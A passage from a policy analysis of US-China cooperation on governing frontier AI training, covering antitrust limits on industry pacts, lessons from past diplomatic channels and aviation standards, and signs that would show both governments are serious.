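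The Trump administration has been hostile to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. This suspicion is reasonable for an exemption that covers a general slowdown, because the largest developers could use such an exemption to protect their position.

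Most of the Chamber's experts oppose an exemption but would welcome guidance, including letters in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wants guidance that clearly protects cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks companies already have several ways to work together (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Guidance would probably be enough for companies to exchange test methods or incident reports.

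A pact that included Chinese developers would be even riskier. In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices, and the makers said their government had required it. The makers lost at trial. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021, partly because Chinese law had required the conduct, but few AI companies would want to depend on a defence that took 16 years to succeed.

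If the two governments impose a waiting period or a halt, their companies don't have to agree on one with each other. An agreement among companies to delay a model may be harder to defend in court than a government rule, though it looks like a milder step. Even the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit don't object to companies asking for regulation.

### Three warnings from US-China diplomacy

In September 2015, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to its companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Chinese intrusions into American companies did fall around that time, but the security company FireEye found that the decline had begun the year before, so the agreement can't have caused all of it.

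A training procedure could avoid this weakness, because whether a run passed 10^26 operations, or whether the developer tested the model on day 58, doesn't depend on anyone's intent. Banning distillation in the same agreement would bring the weakness back, since the two governments would have to decide whether officials in Beijing knew what a company was doing. The agreement should therefore leave distillation out. As with cyber theft, however, most violations would still happen out of sight.

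After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Lim and Kok recall that American officials also failed to reach Chinese leaders in 1999, after US planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

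The AI incident channel could easily have the same fault. A minister who answers a call during a crisis may have to respond before the government has agreed on a position. Written notices between technical offices would be easier to answer, since the receiving office could confirm receipt without discussing blame. Routine use would also help. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour, so either side would have quickly noticed a failure.

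The greatest threat to regular talks is a dispute over another issue. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended military and law enforcement dialogues and climate talks. It could suspend AI talks in the same way. Because AI talks are part of the trade consultations, they could also stop if the tariff truce collapses. In Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi's call for coordination on AI comes shortly before a warning to avoid "major disruptions" over Taiwan.

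Godek and Elmgren model their standing body on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find the talks useful. But China cancelled these meetings too in August 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024. A developer could have completed the example run, including reinforcement learning, five times in those 20 months.

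Cooperation can resume after a suspension. In Shenzhen, Xi praised joint work on illegal drugs and the return of migrants, both of which China had suspended in 2022. But a training procedure would not work with such a long gap between meetings. If each country put the tests and halts into its own law, developers would still have to follow them if talks stopped. But each country would stop receiving the other's notices, and the trigger would go out of date.

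### Why aviation standards have lasted

Shared aviation standards have survived much worse relations than those between the United States and China today. Under a 1944 convention, governments agree on minimum rules for aircraft, crews and air traffic through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. A country that departs from a standard has to report the difference. Other countries generally have to recognise the certificates of aircraft that meet the minimum, and can keep out those that don't. Airlines want foreign routes, so governments have a strong reason to comply.

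The rules have also kept Americans and Chinese working together at difficult moments. When a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, American investigators took part because the country that designs an aircraft has a right to join the investigation. They helped recover data from the flight recorders. But the rules didn't make China fully open, and it had still not published a final report three years later.

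AI training shares some of these conditions. Both countries want to avoid accidents, and only a few companies build the most advanced systems. But a plane crash is public, while a failed test on day 58 may be known only to the developer. Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, much longer than AI models. The largest difference is that a developer needs no foreign permission to train a model, so other countries have no equivalent of landing rights to withdraw.

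The two governments could create something similar by allowing only developers that follow the procedure to sell in their markets. This would be a weak incentive at present, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, and Americans can download Chinese open-weight models from anywhere. Access to other countries might matter more. If Europe and the Gulf states accepted only models whose developers had followed the common procedure, American and Chinese companies would risk losing customers there by not following it.

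### What to watch for in the next rounds

Both governments could have reasons to talk without wanting rules. Kimmel mentions using talks to look responsible or to delay binding agreements. Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat in Beijing, argued in July that Americans can learn from dialogue where Chinese AI is going and what its vulnerabilities are (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). That is a good reason for Washington to attend, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send people who know little. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks competition makes strong joint action very difficult (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

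The most useful signs are therefore actions that a government would avoid if it weren't serious. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both governments want a common procedure. If they do, there is a 90% chance that they will issue another joint appeal for human control, but if they don't, the chance is still 80%. Such an appeal would raise the estimate only to 11%. If one government instead privately reported an embarrassing incident at one of its own companies, which has a 50% chance of happening if both are serious and 5% if they aren't, the estimate would rise from 10% to 53%. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why another statement of principle would be weak evidence that both governments are serious.

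Several other actions would be good evidence:

- Both delegations include people who test models, and the same people return for the next round.
- The governments publish a list of incidents they must report, with deadlines.
- CAISI and a Chinese laboratory test the same model and publish their results, including where they disagree.
- Each government requires its own developers to give notice before a large run, and both count operations in the same way.
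- Officials discuss what should happen during training, as well as before release.

The domestic notice rules would be the strongest of these signs, because they would burden a government's own companies. An earlier sign may be whether the channel keeps working during a dispute. If the trade talks broke down when the tariff truce expires in January and the two incident offices still exchanged test messages that week, the channel would already have done better than the defence telephone line.
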